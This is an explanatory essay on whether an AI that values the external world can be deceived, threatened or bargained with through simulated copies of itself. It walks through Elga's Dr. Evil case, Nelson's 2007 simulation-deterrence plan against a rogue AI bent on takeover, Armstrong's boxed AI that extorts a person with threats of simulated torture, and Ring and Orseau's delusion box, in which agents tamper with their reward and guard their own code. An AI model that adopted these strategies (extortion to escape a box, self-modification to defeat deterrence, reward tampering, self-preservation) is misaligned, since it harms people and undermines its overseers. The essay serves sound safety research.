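# Whether an AI That Values the External World Is Indifferent to What Its Simulated Copies Perceive

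## Valuing perceptions and valuing the world

Because an AI is a computer program, anyone who has a copy can run many instances of it and choose what input each one receives. Suppose an AI wants paperclips. This means only that its utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) gives higher numbers to outcomes with more paperclips, and that the AI takes the action with the highest expected number. One instance of this AI runs a real factory. Another party runs N more instances and feeds each of them camera images, sensor readings and messages from a simulated environment that looks exactly like the factory.

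Each of those N instances is a simulated copy, meaning that its inputs come from a computation and it cannot tell this from the inside. The simulator is the party who runs the computation and decides what a copy perceives and what follows from its choices. The simulator's computer is in the outer world, which is base reality if it is not itself a simulation.

A simulator might try to influence the AI by showing its simulated copies things that are false, threatening to make their perceptions dreadful unless they cooperate, or promising them something in return for cooperating. According to a common view, none of this can work on an AI whose goal concerns the external world, such as one that wants paperclips rather than the sight of paperclips. Its proponents infer from this goal that the AI is indifferent to what its simulated copies perceive, and from this indifference that nobody can deceive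 it, threaten it or bargain with it through simulations. The view is intuitive, but checking either inference requires a more exact account of what it is to value the world.

### Two utility functions

Write h for the agent's history so far, the sequence of its actions and perceptions: a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜeₜ. A perception may include a reward, a number that serves as a score. A perceptual agent has a utility function U(h) that ranks histories by the perceptions in them. It picks the action a that maximises

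EU(a) = Σ P(h′ | h, a) · U(h′), summed over the complete histories h′ that may follow.

A world-state agent has a utility function U(w), where w is a full description of how a world goes, including everything in it that the agent never observes. It picks the action that maximises

EU(a) = Σ P(w | h, a) · U(w), summed over worlds w.

The history h still appears in the second formula, but only to the left of the dot, where it is evidence about which world is actual.

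The best-known perceptual agent in theoretical work is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer could run exactly. AIXI maximises the reward that arrives with its perceptions, averaged over all computable environments, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper bound on one formal measure of intelligence. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions, but these functions still rank histories of interaction. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows the contrast with world-state agents most plainly, by defining a reward agent and a "utility agent" side by side. The reward agent evaluates each action by the reward it expects to observe, while the utility agent uses the utility of the resulting state, and the observed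 reward does not appear in its formula. In the paper's example of a chess program, a sufficiently intelligent reward agent alters its own sensors so that they always report a win, while the utility agent tries to reach a winning position on the board.

In the paperclip factory, an AI has a screen that shows a count of paperclips and two buttons, Make and Show. Make starts the machines, which have a 90% chance of producing 100 paperclips and a 10% chance of jamming. Starting them also cuts the cable to the screen, which will read 0 from then on. Show leaves the machines off and permanently sets the screen to 100. Two agents face this choice with the same history and the same beliefs about what each button does. The perceptual agent's utility is the number on the screen, and the world-state agent's utility is the number of paperclips in existence.

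| | Make | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, perceptual agent | 0 | 100 |
| Expected utility, world-state agent | 0.9 × 100 = 90 | 0 |

The perceptual agent presses Show and the world-state agent presses Make, and neither is mistaken about the facts. Peter de Blanc's post *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) drew this distinction for human choices, and a commenter there gave an example with two pills. One pill cures your dying friend but leaves you convinced for life that he died. If you take the other, he dies, but you are convinced that he is well and living far away. The commenter presumed that most people would choose the cure.

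Another commenter on the same post raised the old objection that an agent has only its sense data to go on, so any utility function it can compute must be a function of sense data. The premise is right, but the conclusion is less of a problem than it seems. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) showed how to write the values of a world-state agent as a function of histories. The agent infers a model of its environment from the history, computes the probability of each internal state of the environment, and averages the utilities of those states, weighted by those probabilities. In the notation above, V(h) = Σ P(w | h) · U(w). By the law of total expectation, averaging V over the histories that might follow an action gives the same figure as averaging U over worlds directly, so an agent that maximises V presses the same buttons as the world-state agent.

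Hibbard stresses that such a function needs the agent's actions as well as its observations. In the factory, a reading of 100 is normally good evidence of 100 paperclips. After the agent has pressed Show, the same reading is no evidence of how many paperclips there are, and only the record of the button press distinguishes the two cases.

So the variable in an agent's utility function does not settle whether the agent values perceptions or the world. A better test is to change what the agent believes about its instruments. If it becomes convinced that the screen is broken, a world-state agent stops ranking "the screen reads 100" above "the screen reads 0", while a perceptual agent keeps the same ranking.

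Robert Nozick described a human version of this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to imagine an experience machine that could give them any experiences they liked for as long as they liked. If pleasure were the only good, a person would have every reason to plug in, so anyone who hesitates seems to value something besides how life feels from within. Everitt and Hutter apply the case to their two agents and conclude that the reward agent would enter the machine and the utility agent would not. But Nozick's reader chooses from outside the machine, knowing what it is, while a simulated copy is already inside and has no way to check. The thought experiment is therefore relevant to what an agent would choose for itself, but hardly at all to what someone else can do to it.

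### Not knowing which instance one is

Suppose now that the paperclip AI learns, on good evidence, that N simulated copies of it exist and that each has just learned the same thing. It may know exactly how many instances there are and where their computers are, and still not know which instance it is. This is self-locating uncertainty, which philosophers describe using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked, so two centred worlds can agree on everything that happens and differ only in who "I" am.

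The standard treatment is Elga (2004), *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, that the duplicate is reading the same message, and that it will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should have as much credence (the probability he assigns to a proposition) that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. The general principle is that we should give equal credence to centred worlds when they belong to the same possible world and the individuals marked in them cannot tell their situations apart.

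Elga's argument for it uses a simpler case. Researchers put Al to sleep, toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and duplicate him whichever way it lands. On waking, Al should give heads a credence of 10%. He should also give heads 10% on the supposition that he is Al, because the toss has no bearing on who he is. The contested premise is that he should still give heads 10% on the supposition that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Elga defends this premise with a variant in which only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows only that one of these two possibilities holds, and seems to have learned nothing new about the coin.

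The equality follows in a line. Let x be Al's credence that he is Al. "Heads and Al" then gets 0.1x and "tails and the duplicate" gets 0.9(1 − x), and the contested premise requires that

0.1x / (0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)) = 0.1,

which only x = ½ satisfies. But the same algebra shows how much the premise carries. Given the other two, it is equivalent to the conclusion, and a person who starts from some other value of x has no reason to grant it. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, attacks the principle more broadly. Indifference principles, he argues, usually confuse risk with uncertainty (roughly, they treat not knowing the odds as knowing that the odds are even), and they tend to produce incoherent results in paradoxical cases. He also finds difficulties in the notion of evidence that Elga uses.

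If the principle holds, and if it covers programs with identical inputs as it covers people, the paperclip AI should assign a credence of 1/(N + 1) to being the instance in the real factory. With 999 copies, that is one in a thousand. But Elga restricts the principle to instances within one possible world. He rejects as absurd the stronger claim that one should also assign equal credence to being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. The number of copies therefore matters only if the AI already believes that they exist, not merely that somebody could run them.

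What should the AI do with its one in a thousand? Its expected utility is now a sum over pairs, a world w and a position i within it:

EU(a) = Σ P(w, i | h, a) · U(w).

The AI does not know which instance it is, so the position i appears in the probability, but it does not appear in the utility because the number of paperclips in a world is the same whichever instance the AI is. Suppose a working button makes 100 paperclips if the real instance presses it and none if a copy does. With one real instance among a thousand, pressing makes 0.1 paperclips in expectation and doing nothing makes none, so the AI presses. If it instead reasons that all thousand instances will act as it does, since they run the same program on the same inputs, pressing makes the full 100 and the AI still presses.

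I think this is the part of the common view that is correct, and it doesn't depend on any special resolve by the AI. As long as nothing a copy does changes the number of paperclips, the possibility of being a copy reduces the expected value of every option by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. A perceptual agent in the same position isn't protected in this way, because there is a 99.9% probability that the simulator controls everything it will ever perceive.

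### Four meanings of "indifferent"

The calculation also shows how much the word "indifferent" has to cover. When people call a world-state agent indifferent to its simulated copies, they may mean any of these:

- it places no final value on what the copies perceive, that is, no value on it for its own sake;
- false perceptions do not mislead it;
- threats against the copies do not move it;
- offers made to the copies do not move it.

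The absence of final value is not true by definition, though it looks like the safest of the four. The domain of a utility function is the set of things to which it assigns numbers, and its content is which features of those things raise or lower the numbers. "World-state agent" describes a domain. A copy's perceptions lie inside that domain because they are physical events, patterns of charge in the simulator's computer in the outer world, so a complete description of the world would include them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, makes the general point that such agents must reason about themselves "as just another physical system".

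Nothing therefore prevents a function over worlds from counting those perceptions. Let

U(w) = (paperclips in w) + k · (copies in w that see a full warehouse).

Suppose an AI scores a world by its number of paperclips plus k times the number of simulated copies that perceive full warehouses. With k = 0, this is the paperclip AI, and a world with 100 paperclips and no such copies scores higher than a world with 90 paperclips and 1,000 such copies, 100 to 90. With k = 0.1, the second world scores higher, 190 to 100. In both cases the AI is scoring states of the world, and only the features that count toward the score have changed.

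The example is artificial, but less artificial goals behave the same way. An AI that wants every mind to be happy is a world-state agent, and if its simulated copies have experiences at all, it has as much reason to care about theirs as about anyone's. People who have preferences about the world can still disagree about how much identical copies should count. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a choice between an option that keeps at least one copy running and a fair gamble, at 99:1 odds, that would either save all the copies or lose them all. An organisation with a version of utilitarian ethics is indifferent between the two. The post favours keeping one copy for certain, on the intuition that further identical copies add little.

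Everitt and Hutter met the same difficulty in their formal setting. They divide a state into an "inner" part, such as the position on the chessboard, and a part that describes how the agent has tampered with its own reward signal. They prove that a utility agent has no incentive to deceive itself if its utility depends on the inner part alone. Without that condition the result fails, and they give a counterexample: a utility function over states whose value is simply the reward that the agent observes in that state. It is a perceptual goal in the dress of a world-state goal, and it favours tampering as strongly as any reward agent does. (The tampering itself, for which Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, introduced a formal device called the delusion box, is a separate matter from what a simulator does to a copy.)

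An AI with utility function U is indifferent to what its simulated copies perceive if U(w) = U(w′) whenever worlds w and w′ differ only in what those copies perceive. The paperclip AI meets this condition, at least if simulated paperclips don't count as paperclips, but many other agents that value states of the world do not.

An agent that meets the condition can still be misled. A world-state agent chooses by P(w | h, a), and h consists largely of perceptions, so whoever controls the perceptions can influence those probabilities. Hibbard's note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, however much he values his health. Everitt and Hutter likewise caution that although the agent they design has no incentive to corrupt its own signals, somebody else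 might still corrupt them. False images do more harm to the goals of a world-state agent than to those of a perceptual one. The perceptual agent in the factory wanted the screen to read 100, so a simulator that makes it read 100 fulfills the agent's goal.

A threat to an agent's copies can also influence the agent even if it places no final value on them. Dr. Evil says he does not care what happens to any duplicates, but a threat to torture one still moves him because he may be that duplicate and he cares what happens to himself. His utility function depends on the position i as well as on the world w. Any goal with the word "I" in it has this form. An AI that wants "the paperclips that I own" has no definite ranking of worlds until "I" is assigned to a particular instance, and a copy that applied the goal to itself would care about its own holdings. The plain paperclip AI's goal has no such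 term, so it has no reason to fear dreadful perceptions.

A simulator can, however, threaten to melt down real paperclips in the outer world if the copy refuses to cooperate, or offer to make more of them if it agrees. Either would directly affect U(w), and either breaks the assumption behind the calculation with the thousand instances, that nothing a copy does changes the number of paperclips. The AI's decision then depends on how likely it thinks it is to be a copy, whether it believes the simulator will follow through, and how many paperclips are at stake.

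## Deterring an AI by simulating it: the debate from 2007

In August 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to deter a future AI that nobody could stop once it existed. The plan is to promise to run simulated copies of that AI later. Nelson posted it to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and its dangers, and developed it on his blog until the end of the year. The AI in the plan has no interest in its perceptions, which is odd for a proposal about simulations.

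### Nelson's promise

Nelson asks his readers to pretend that only two futures are possible. In 2040, people either build a strong friendly AI and all is well, or accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to perform a calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI absorbs the internet, invents self-replicating nanobots and prepares to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect. Nothing anyone does before 2040 can make either future more likely. Nelson asks what a person in 2007 can do to stop the rogue AI from killing everyone.

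Nelson's answer is to make a loud, public and credible promise:

1. If the friendly AI comes first, the promiser waits until things have settled down, say until 2050, and then asks it to build a copy of the rogue AI that never existed.
2. The copy receives the beliefs, goals and observations that the rogue AI would have had, so it has no reliable way of knowing that it is a copy.
3. The copy runs until it believes that it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
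4. If it goes ahead, the promiser pulls the plug and the copy never calculates C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, the promiser lets it finish.

The rogue AI of 2040 has read everything on the internet, including this promise. It can't rule out that the year is really 2050 and that it is the copy, in which case it would lose C by destroying humanity. So it may hold back, even though nobody in 2040 has any power over it. Nelson thought the plan had a low but non-zero chance of working.

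An AI that wants to complete a single finite calculation, C, would attack humanity only because people might otherwise switch it off before it finishes. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of completing C if it takes over the Earth and a 99% chance if it leaves people alone. If its credence that it is the simulated copy is q, taking over completes C with probability 0.999 × (1 − q), since a copy that tries to take over does not get C completed. Leaving people alone completes C with probability 0.99 whether or not the AI is the copy. The AI therefore does better to leave people alone if q is above about 0.9%.

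Elga's indifference principle does not settle whether q is that high, because it applies only within one possible world, and Nelson's rogue AI and its simulated copy exist in different futures. The AI must also estimate how likely each future was and how likely people in the friendly future were to keep the promise. If the two futures were equally likely and the chance of anyone keeping the promise was 2%, the odds that the AI is simulated are 0.01 to 0.5, so q is just under 2%. The threat works in this example, but the result depends heavily on guesses about people's reliability in 2050.

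When users of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, later discussed the plan, one critic objected that nobody could promise to simulate every possible rogue AI. One might want large Mersenne primes, another the digits of π, and another some constant that matters only to a single mathematician's research. A defender replied that the friendly AI need only draw at random from an estimate of the rogue AIs that people might have built. The critic answered that there are so many possible calculations that any particular AI should still think it very unlikely that it is a copy. This answer seems mistaken. If there are K equally likely goals and the friendly AI runs one randomly drawn copy, the chance that the copy has a given goal is 1/K, but so is the chance that the rogue AI in the other future had that goal. The two factors cancel, so an AI's odds of being a copy are the same as if only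 one goal were possible.

Nelson also didn't want the plan to depend on his own choice of threat, so he suggested asking the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have been most effective to make in 2007, and then acting as if he had made it. On his blog, he turned this into an "Open Promise" with limits. Keeping it could take no more than about a hundred-thousandth of people's resources, and nobody would have to do anything they considered blatantly unethical, which could include inflicting pain on simulated beings.

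In a short post that December, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that Elga had described a similar approach three years earlier, with humans in place of AIs. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender but is "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion, and Nelson guessed that Elga himself would not surrender. Nelson had already conceded in November that neither he nor his readers would ever accept this line of reasoning. He was asking whether an AI might accept it even though a human wouldn't.

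### What a copy loses when the simulator stops it

One LessWrong commenter rejected the plan with the words "Bring on the torture!" The commenter argued that whoever controls the substrate (their word for the world whose hardware runs the simulation) can edit anything in the simulation, so an agent that wins in the simulation but loses in the substrate has still lost. If the agent is real, nobody can carry out the threat against it. If it is a copy, it can't affect the outcome that matters, and it should put up with some torture for the sake of the real agent, whose goals it shares.

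Another commenter agreed that a copy and an original could both care only about what the original gets, and that such a copy would sacrifice itself willingly. But Nelson had given his AI a different goal, to have C computed. Even inside a simulation, "its computation of C would be completely real", because physical hardware has to run through the steps. A simulator who aborts the copy therefore destroys something the AI values, whether the AI is the copy or the original.

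The reply is correct about Nelson's case, but only because the friendly future contains no original rogue AI, a detail the exchange left unstated. If the copy does not compute C there, probably nobody does. Suppose instead that the original and its copies exist in the same world, as Dr. Evil and his duplicate do, and that the AI wants C computed at least once. The original can then refuse, take over the Earth and finish C, which achieves the goal however many copies the simulator stops. For the threat to work in that world, the AI would have to want something more, such as for C to be computed as many times as possible, or to be the one that completes C.

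Nelson's AI is therefore a world-state agent that a simulator can threaten. Its utility function ranks worlds by whether they contain a finished calculation of C, regardless of what any copy sees. The AI is vulnerable because simulating the calculation actually performs it, whereas simulating a paperclip produces at best a description of one.

The commenter who had defended the substrate conceded that the boundary blurs in this "particular contrived example", but doubted that it would for many real goals. Computing is a physical process, so under a coherent theory "computing C" might mean something like storing the result in a particular medium. An AI that wants the result in its own memory banks in base reality loses nothing when somebody stops a copy. Which of these things a goal refers to is discussed in the section on what counts as the valued thing inside a simulation.

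A participant in the same discussion pointed out that an AI that doesn't regard simulated paperclips as paperclips would destroy humanity anyway, since it would lose nothing if it turned out to be a copy. A defender of the plan agreed but said the plan is meant for AIs with satiable goals, which a finite achievement can satisfy. Satiability doesn't help here, because an AI that wants exactly 100 real paperclips still loses nothing if the simulator shuts a copy down, even though its goal is as satiable as wanting C to 400 decimal places.

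Nelson had seen the problem in his post *Things that could go wrong* (2007), which lists six ways an AI might turn out to be "deterrence-proof". The last is a goal that refers explicitly to things "outside any simulation". He considers the AI irrational in the first four cases, which include an AI with a built-in axiom that its world is real, because AIs in its situation would on average achieve more if they took the possibility of simulation seriously. He rightly does not say this of an AI whose goal lies outside any simulation, because such an AI can give the simulation hypothesis all the credence it deserves and still have no reason to comply.

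### How many copies a threat needs

Someone else in the LessWrong discussion tried to express the disagreement in numbers. An agent must comply or refuse, thinks it 50% likely that it is a simulated copy, and faces these payoffs:

| | If real | If simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | +10 |
| Refuse | +50 | −100 |

At face value, complying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25, so the agent complies. The commenter then suggested that the view about the substrate amounts to multiplying simulated payoffs by a small weight, perhaps 0.001. If m is the weight, complying is better when

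−10 + 10m > 50 − 100m,

or m > 6/11, about 0.55. At 0.001 the agent refuses by a wide margin. The defender of the substrate cheerfully called this a "generous misinterpretation", having meant only to separate goods that are just as good in a simulation, such as pleasure, from accomplishments, which depend on real constraints.

The example generalises easily. Let G be what an agent gains by refusing if it is real, and L what it loses by refusing if it is a copy. In the table, G is 60 and L is 110. With one real instance and N copies, all equally likely, complying is better when

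N/(N + 1) × L > 1/(N + 1) × G,

which simplifies to N × L > G. If the agent gives simulated losses a weight of m, the condition becomes m × N × L > G. For the payoffs above, the smallest number of copies that makes the agent comply is:

| Weight on simulated losses | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 546 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

Caring less about simulations therefore gives an agent only limited protection, because a simulator with a large computer can offset a small weight by running more copies. A paperclip AI that counts only real paperclips gives simulated ones a weight of exactly zero, so L = 0 unless the simulator ties a copy's refusal to some loss in the outer world. With L = 0, N × L never exceeds a positive G, however many copies the simulator runs. The AI may still be partly vulnerable if it is unsure what its goal covers. If it thinks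 there is a one in a thousand chance that simulated paperclips count, it in effect gives them a weight of 0.001.

Perceptual agents are at the other extreme. An October 2007 draft on Nelson's blog considers a version of AIXI with limited computing power, whose reward in each cycle is 0 or 1. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody knows this, and a coin toss decides who gets to try. Alice announces beforehand that if she wins, her friendly AI will also build AIXI, feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and cut off all its reward unless it leaves people reasonably free. Nelson values a complete takeover at 1 for a real AIXI and 0 for a simulated one, and sparing people at 0.999 for both. G is then 0.001 and L is 0.999, so AIXI should spare people if its credence that it is in the simulation is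 above one in a thousand.

AIXI arrives at this credence by weighing the programs that could have produced its observations, not by counting instances. Each additional bit of length halves a program's probability. The programs for "Alice won" and "Bob won" are almost the same, except that one locates AIXI as, say, the second powerful AI ever to exist and the other as the first. Since a thousandth is about 2⁻¹⁰, the threat works as long as the program for the simulation is at most about ten bits longer than the other.

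Nelson pointed out that AIXI will ignore the threat if Alice's friendly AI becomes too complicated for it to predict. His AIXI treats any future it can't compute as zero reward forever, so it would expect zero reward in the simulated case whatever it did, and L would fall to zero. The friendly AI therefore has to remain predictable to the AI it is threatening, which Nelson thought might be hard to arrange.

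A threat can also fail because G is too large, even if the agent cares about simulated outcomes. Suppose an AI values simulated paperclips as much as real ones. It can make 10³⁰ paperclips by taking over the real world or a million by cooperating, and a simulator will let a cooperative copy make a million. If its utility is the number of paperclips, G is about 10³⁰ and L is a million, so the simulator needs more than 10²⁴ copies. If its utility is instead n/(n + 1000), where n is the number of paperclips, utility keeps rising with n but never reaches 1. A million paperclips then give a utility of 0.999 and 10³⁰ give almost exactly 1, so G is about 0.001 and a single copy is enough. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) makes the general point that an AI with a bounded goal has more reason to cooperate, because more of its expected utility depends on what happens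 if it is simulated. An AI with an insatiable goal may act as if it is real even when it thinks this is unlikely.

A recent revival of deterrence also depends on what the AI values. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a worldview for AIs, "Simulation Theology", in which our world is a simulation whose value lies in the training of humanity. Harm to humanity makes it more likely that whoever runs the simulation will end it, and no agent inside can observe how much harm is too much. The threatened loss is the end of the whole simulation rather than of one AI, so the deterrent does not require an AI that values itself above everything, and it gives an AI no reason to resist being switched off. But the end of the simulation is a loss only to an agent that values something in it. An AI that cared solely about paperclips outside all simulations would have nothing to fear, however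 firmly it believed the doctrine. The proposal relies first on getting the AI to share the simulation's purpose and uses deterrence as support.

### Committing to ignore threats

In May 2010, a LessWrong commenter argued that the rogue AI could defeat Nelson's plan if, before looking at the outside world, it modified itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. When the friendly AI later simulated it from the beginning, the simulation would include the self-modification. The friendly AI would then gain nothing by making the threat, because the rogue AI would go ahead regardless.

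The reply was that this works only if the simulator gives up on seeing the modification. If the simulator will punish the copy anyway, an AI that foresees this may decide not to modify itself. Another commenter worked out when it should. An AI that has modified itself to ignore threats always takes over, so it completes C only if it is real, while an unmodified AI can still choose to cooperate. With the earlier figures, the comparison is the same as before: 0.999 × (1 − q) for taking over against 0.99 for cooperating, where q is the AI's credence that it is a copy. The AI should therefore modify itself only if q is below 0.9%. If the simulator's policy is fixed, the commitment achieves no more than an ordinary refusal would.

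The remaining dispute is over whose policy responds to whose. Nelson could claim to have moved first, since he made his promise decades before the AI was expected to exist. But the AI can settle its policy before it reads anything, when it has only its prior expectations about what simulators do. Neither side has an obvious right to insist that the other change its policy, and nobody in these exchanges found a principle that would settle the dispute.

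Nelson points out in his AIXI draft that if an AI cannot consider that it might be in a simulation, its developers can put it in one and watch what it does. An AI that does consider the possibility will behave well in the test, but it can also be deterred by simulation arguments. Nelson allows that there may be AIs in between on which both testing and deterrence work, or neither does.

The simulator has a commitment problem too. By 2050 the danger has passed, and running the copy can't change what happened in 2040, so the simulator seems to have no reason to run it. Michael Vassar, commenting on *Things that could go wrong*, suggested that people might be incapable of the necessary commitment. Nelson allowed a tiny amount of resources for his Open Promise, which makes it easier to keep but doesn't give the simulator a reason to keep it. Better tools for making commitments would help simulators,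 including those that don't mean well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that whatever lets AI agents bind themselves to cooperate may also let them make credible threats. It gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

In another reply to the 2010 objection, a commenter asked what counts as a threat and argued that deterrence is certain to fail only if all AIs ignore threats from everyone, including agents they consider irrational, and if every deterrence simulation is a threat. Nelson's is probably not one. A natural test is to compare the outcome with what the simulator would have done without any hope of influencing anybody. The friendly AI would then have run no copy, and C would probably have remained uncalculated. A copy that refuses leaves the world in that condition,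 while a copy that cooperates gets C. By this test Nelson had made an offer, which an AI that ignores all threats could consistently accept. The message to Dr. Evil is a real threat by the same test, because without it there would have been no duplicate to torture. Other members of the mailing list reworked Nelson's plan into a form of cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs, an idea that returned in the later debate on outside payment.

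### When the AI threatens copies of a person

Stuart Armstrong reversed the roles in a 2010 LessWrong post, *The AI in a box boxes you*. An AI on an isolated computer tries to persuade a man named Dave, through a text terminal, to release it. When that fails, it threatens to create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each one for a thousand subjective years. It then adds that it will put all the copies in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and will torture only those who decide not to let it out. It asks Dave how certain he is that he is really outside the box.

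The AI has made two threats. The first, the plain threat of torture, can work even if Dave is sure that he is the man in the room, as long as he cares about millions of conscious beings who would suffer for a combined total of billions of years. The second, the question about the box, is meant for a Dave who cares about himself. With three million copies, Elga's principle gives him about a one in three million chance of being the original, so N × L is enormous. For him to refuse, G, the harm he would personally suffer from an escaped AI, would have to be even greater.

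A Dave who cares only about what happens to the real Earth has no reason to give in to either threat. Pressing the release button releases nothing if he is a copy, and releases an AI that has just threatened to torture millions if he is the original. He refuses for the same reason as the paperclip AI, however many copies there are. Few people are like this, and most would think worse of someone who was.

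Commenters also doubted that the AI could carry out its threat. It would have to reconstruct Dave's mind from a text conversation, then run millions of copies on whatever hardware it had before he could unplug it. It would also gain nothing by torturing anyone once he had refused. Armstrong answered some of these objections by asking readers to consider an AI that they know from its design to be trustworthy. Another commenter observed that the AI could commit itself to torturing the copies later, if it ever escaped by another route. Nelson had proposed the same kind of promise, but made by humans to an AI.

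One commenter proposed that Dave make a promise of his own, committing himself to ask a future friendly AI for a far larger number of copies in the same situation, each of whom gets a surprise party and a blissful life for refusing. Dave would then be much more likely to be in one of the pleasant simulations than in one of the AI's. Nelson's list in *Things that could go wrong* includes a similar defence for the rogue AI, which might create a large number of simulated copies of itself. But if each side can offset the other's copies with its own, the advantage goes to whoever can run the most, and Elga was uneasy that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". The simulations can also be nested. *Message to Any Future AI*, which lists "Rolf Nelson's attack" among its arguments, tells the AI that it is probably in a test with an unknown number of levels, so even an AI that breaks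 out of one simulation can't be sure that it has reached base reality.

Another commenter on Armstrong's story pointed out that a friendly AI is easier to extort than an unfriendly one, because it cares about simulated people and somebody can threaten to torture them. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't mind. Others answered that one could threaten to melt the maximiser's paperclips. But making a paperclip and then melting it leaves the total unchanged, so the threatener has to reach paperclips that already exist, probably in territory that the maximiser defends. The friendly AI is as much a world-state agent as the paperclip maximiser, but if simulated minds can suffer, an enemy can harm what the friendly AI values using only the enemy's own computers.

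## Why agents that value perceptions deceive themselves: formal results from 2011

Nelson's plan assumed an AI that reasons correctly about its situation. Whether anyone can mislead such an AI is a separate question, and formal work on it began with the simpler question of whether an agent would mislead itself if it could. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave several model agents control over their own perceptions and worked out which would use it. Their set-up has no simulator, and the agent alone decides whether its perceptions will be true.

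### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau put a delusion box between the agent and the rest of its surroundings, which they call the inner environment. Each action has two parts. The first is an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment. The second is a program, d, which the box runs on the observation o that the inner environment returns, so the agent receives d(o) instead of o. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program.

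The box represents any means by which a capable agent might control its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to teach it.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way and differ in what gives them utility and how they weight the future:

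| Agent | Source of utility | Program it gives the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation | Always output the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching the goal | Output those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Output something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | None, or at least not consistently |

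For the reward-seeking agent, let P be its credence that a delusion box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, where the last term generously supposes that honest work earns a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

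P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs a credence of two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 needs about 91%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to rise as high as necessary.

The goal-seeking agent uses the box at a much lower P. Its goal is a condition on its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the condition takes 3 steps, while satisfying it without the box takes 10. Using the box is then worth at least P × 2⁻³, and not using it is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/128.

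The prediction-seeking agent makes many mistakes while it learns a complicated world, and it could avoid nearly all of them by using a box that outputs an endless string of zeros. It also discovers the box relatively early. Many possible environments contain a box, and their combined prior probability is higher than that of the single environment the agent is actually in, so the agent makes fewer errors learning that there is a box than learning everything else.

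The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all environments consistent with its history. Its utility rises as it rules environments out. Observations it programs itself rule out nothing about the inner environment, so the agent has no lasting reason to use the box. The argument covers only an ideal version that already knows the true environment when it plans, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

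This agent is an exception to the rule that agents valuing perceptions deceive themselves. Its utility function ranks histories of interaction, as the other three agents' do, but it can't write its own highest-scoring observations. An agent can program a box to deliver a reward of 1 or a row of zeros, but not to provide information the agent lacks. Self-deception therefore requires both a utility function over perceptions and the ability to produce the perceptions the agent values.

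The results are less rigorous than their notation suggests. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments" and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for stricter work. Still, the reasoning about reward is hard to fault because it needs only the two bounds above.

In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent's code either stays intact or is replaced by a "simpleton" program that makes the box deliver zero reward forever. The ideal reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Once the box supplies a perfect reward, the agent can gain nothing more but could still lose the box, so it may be very active in the world. For the goal-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach a state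 where it can use the box safely.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* treats reward-seekers as a lesser concern, partly because such an agent may not model itself and so could not protect or improve its own hardware. Ring and Orseau's agent does protect itself, but only because they made its code part of the environment it reasons about. If a reward-seeking AI does model itself this way, a simulator has great power over it, since the simulator holds the code of every copy and can stop or alter any of them.

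### Utility functions on a learned model

The three agents that deceive themselves all value something that depends only on their observations. Two papers from the same period proposed other ways to give an agent its values.

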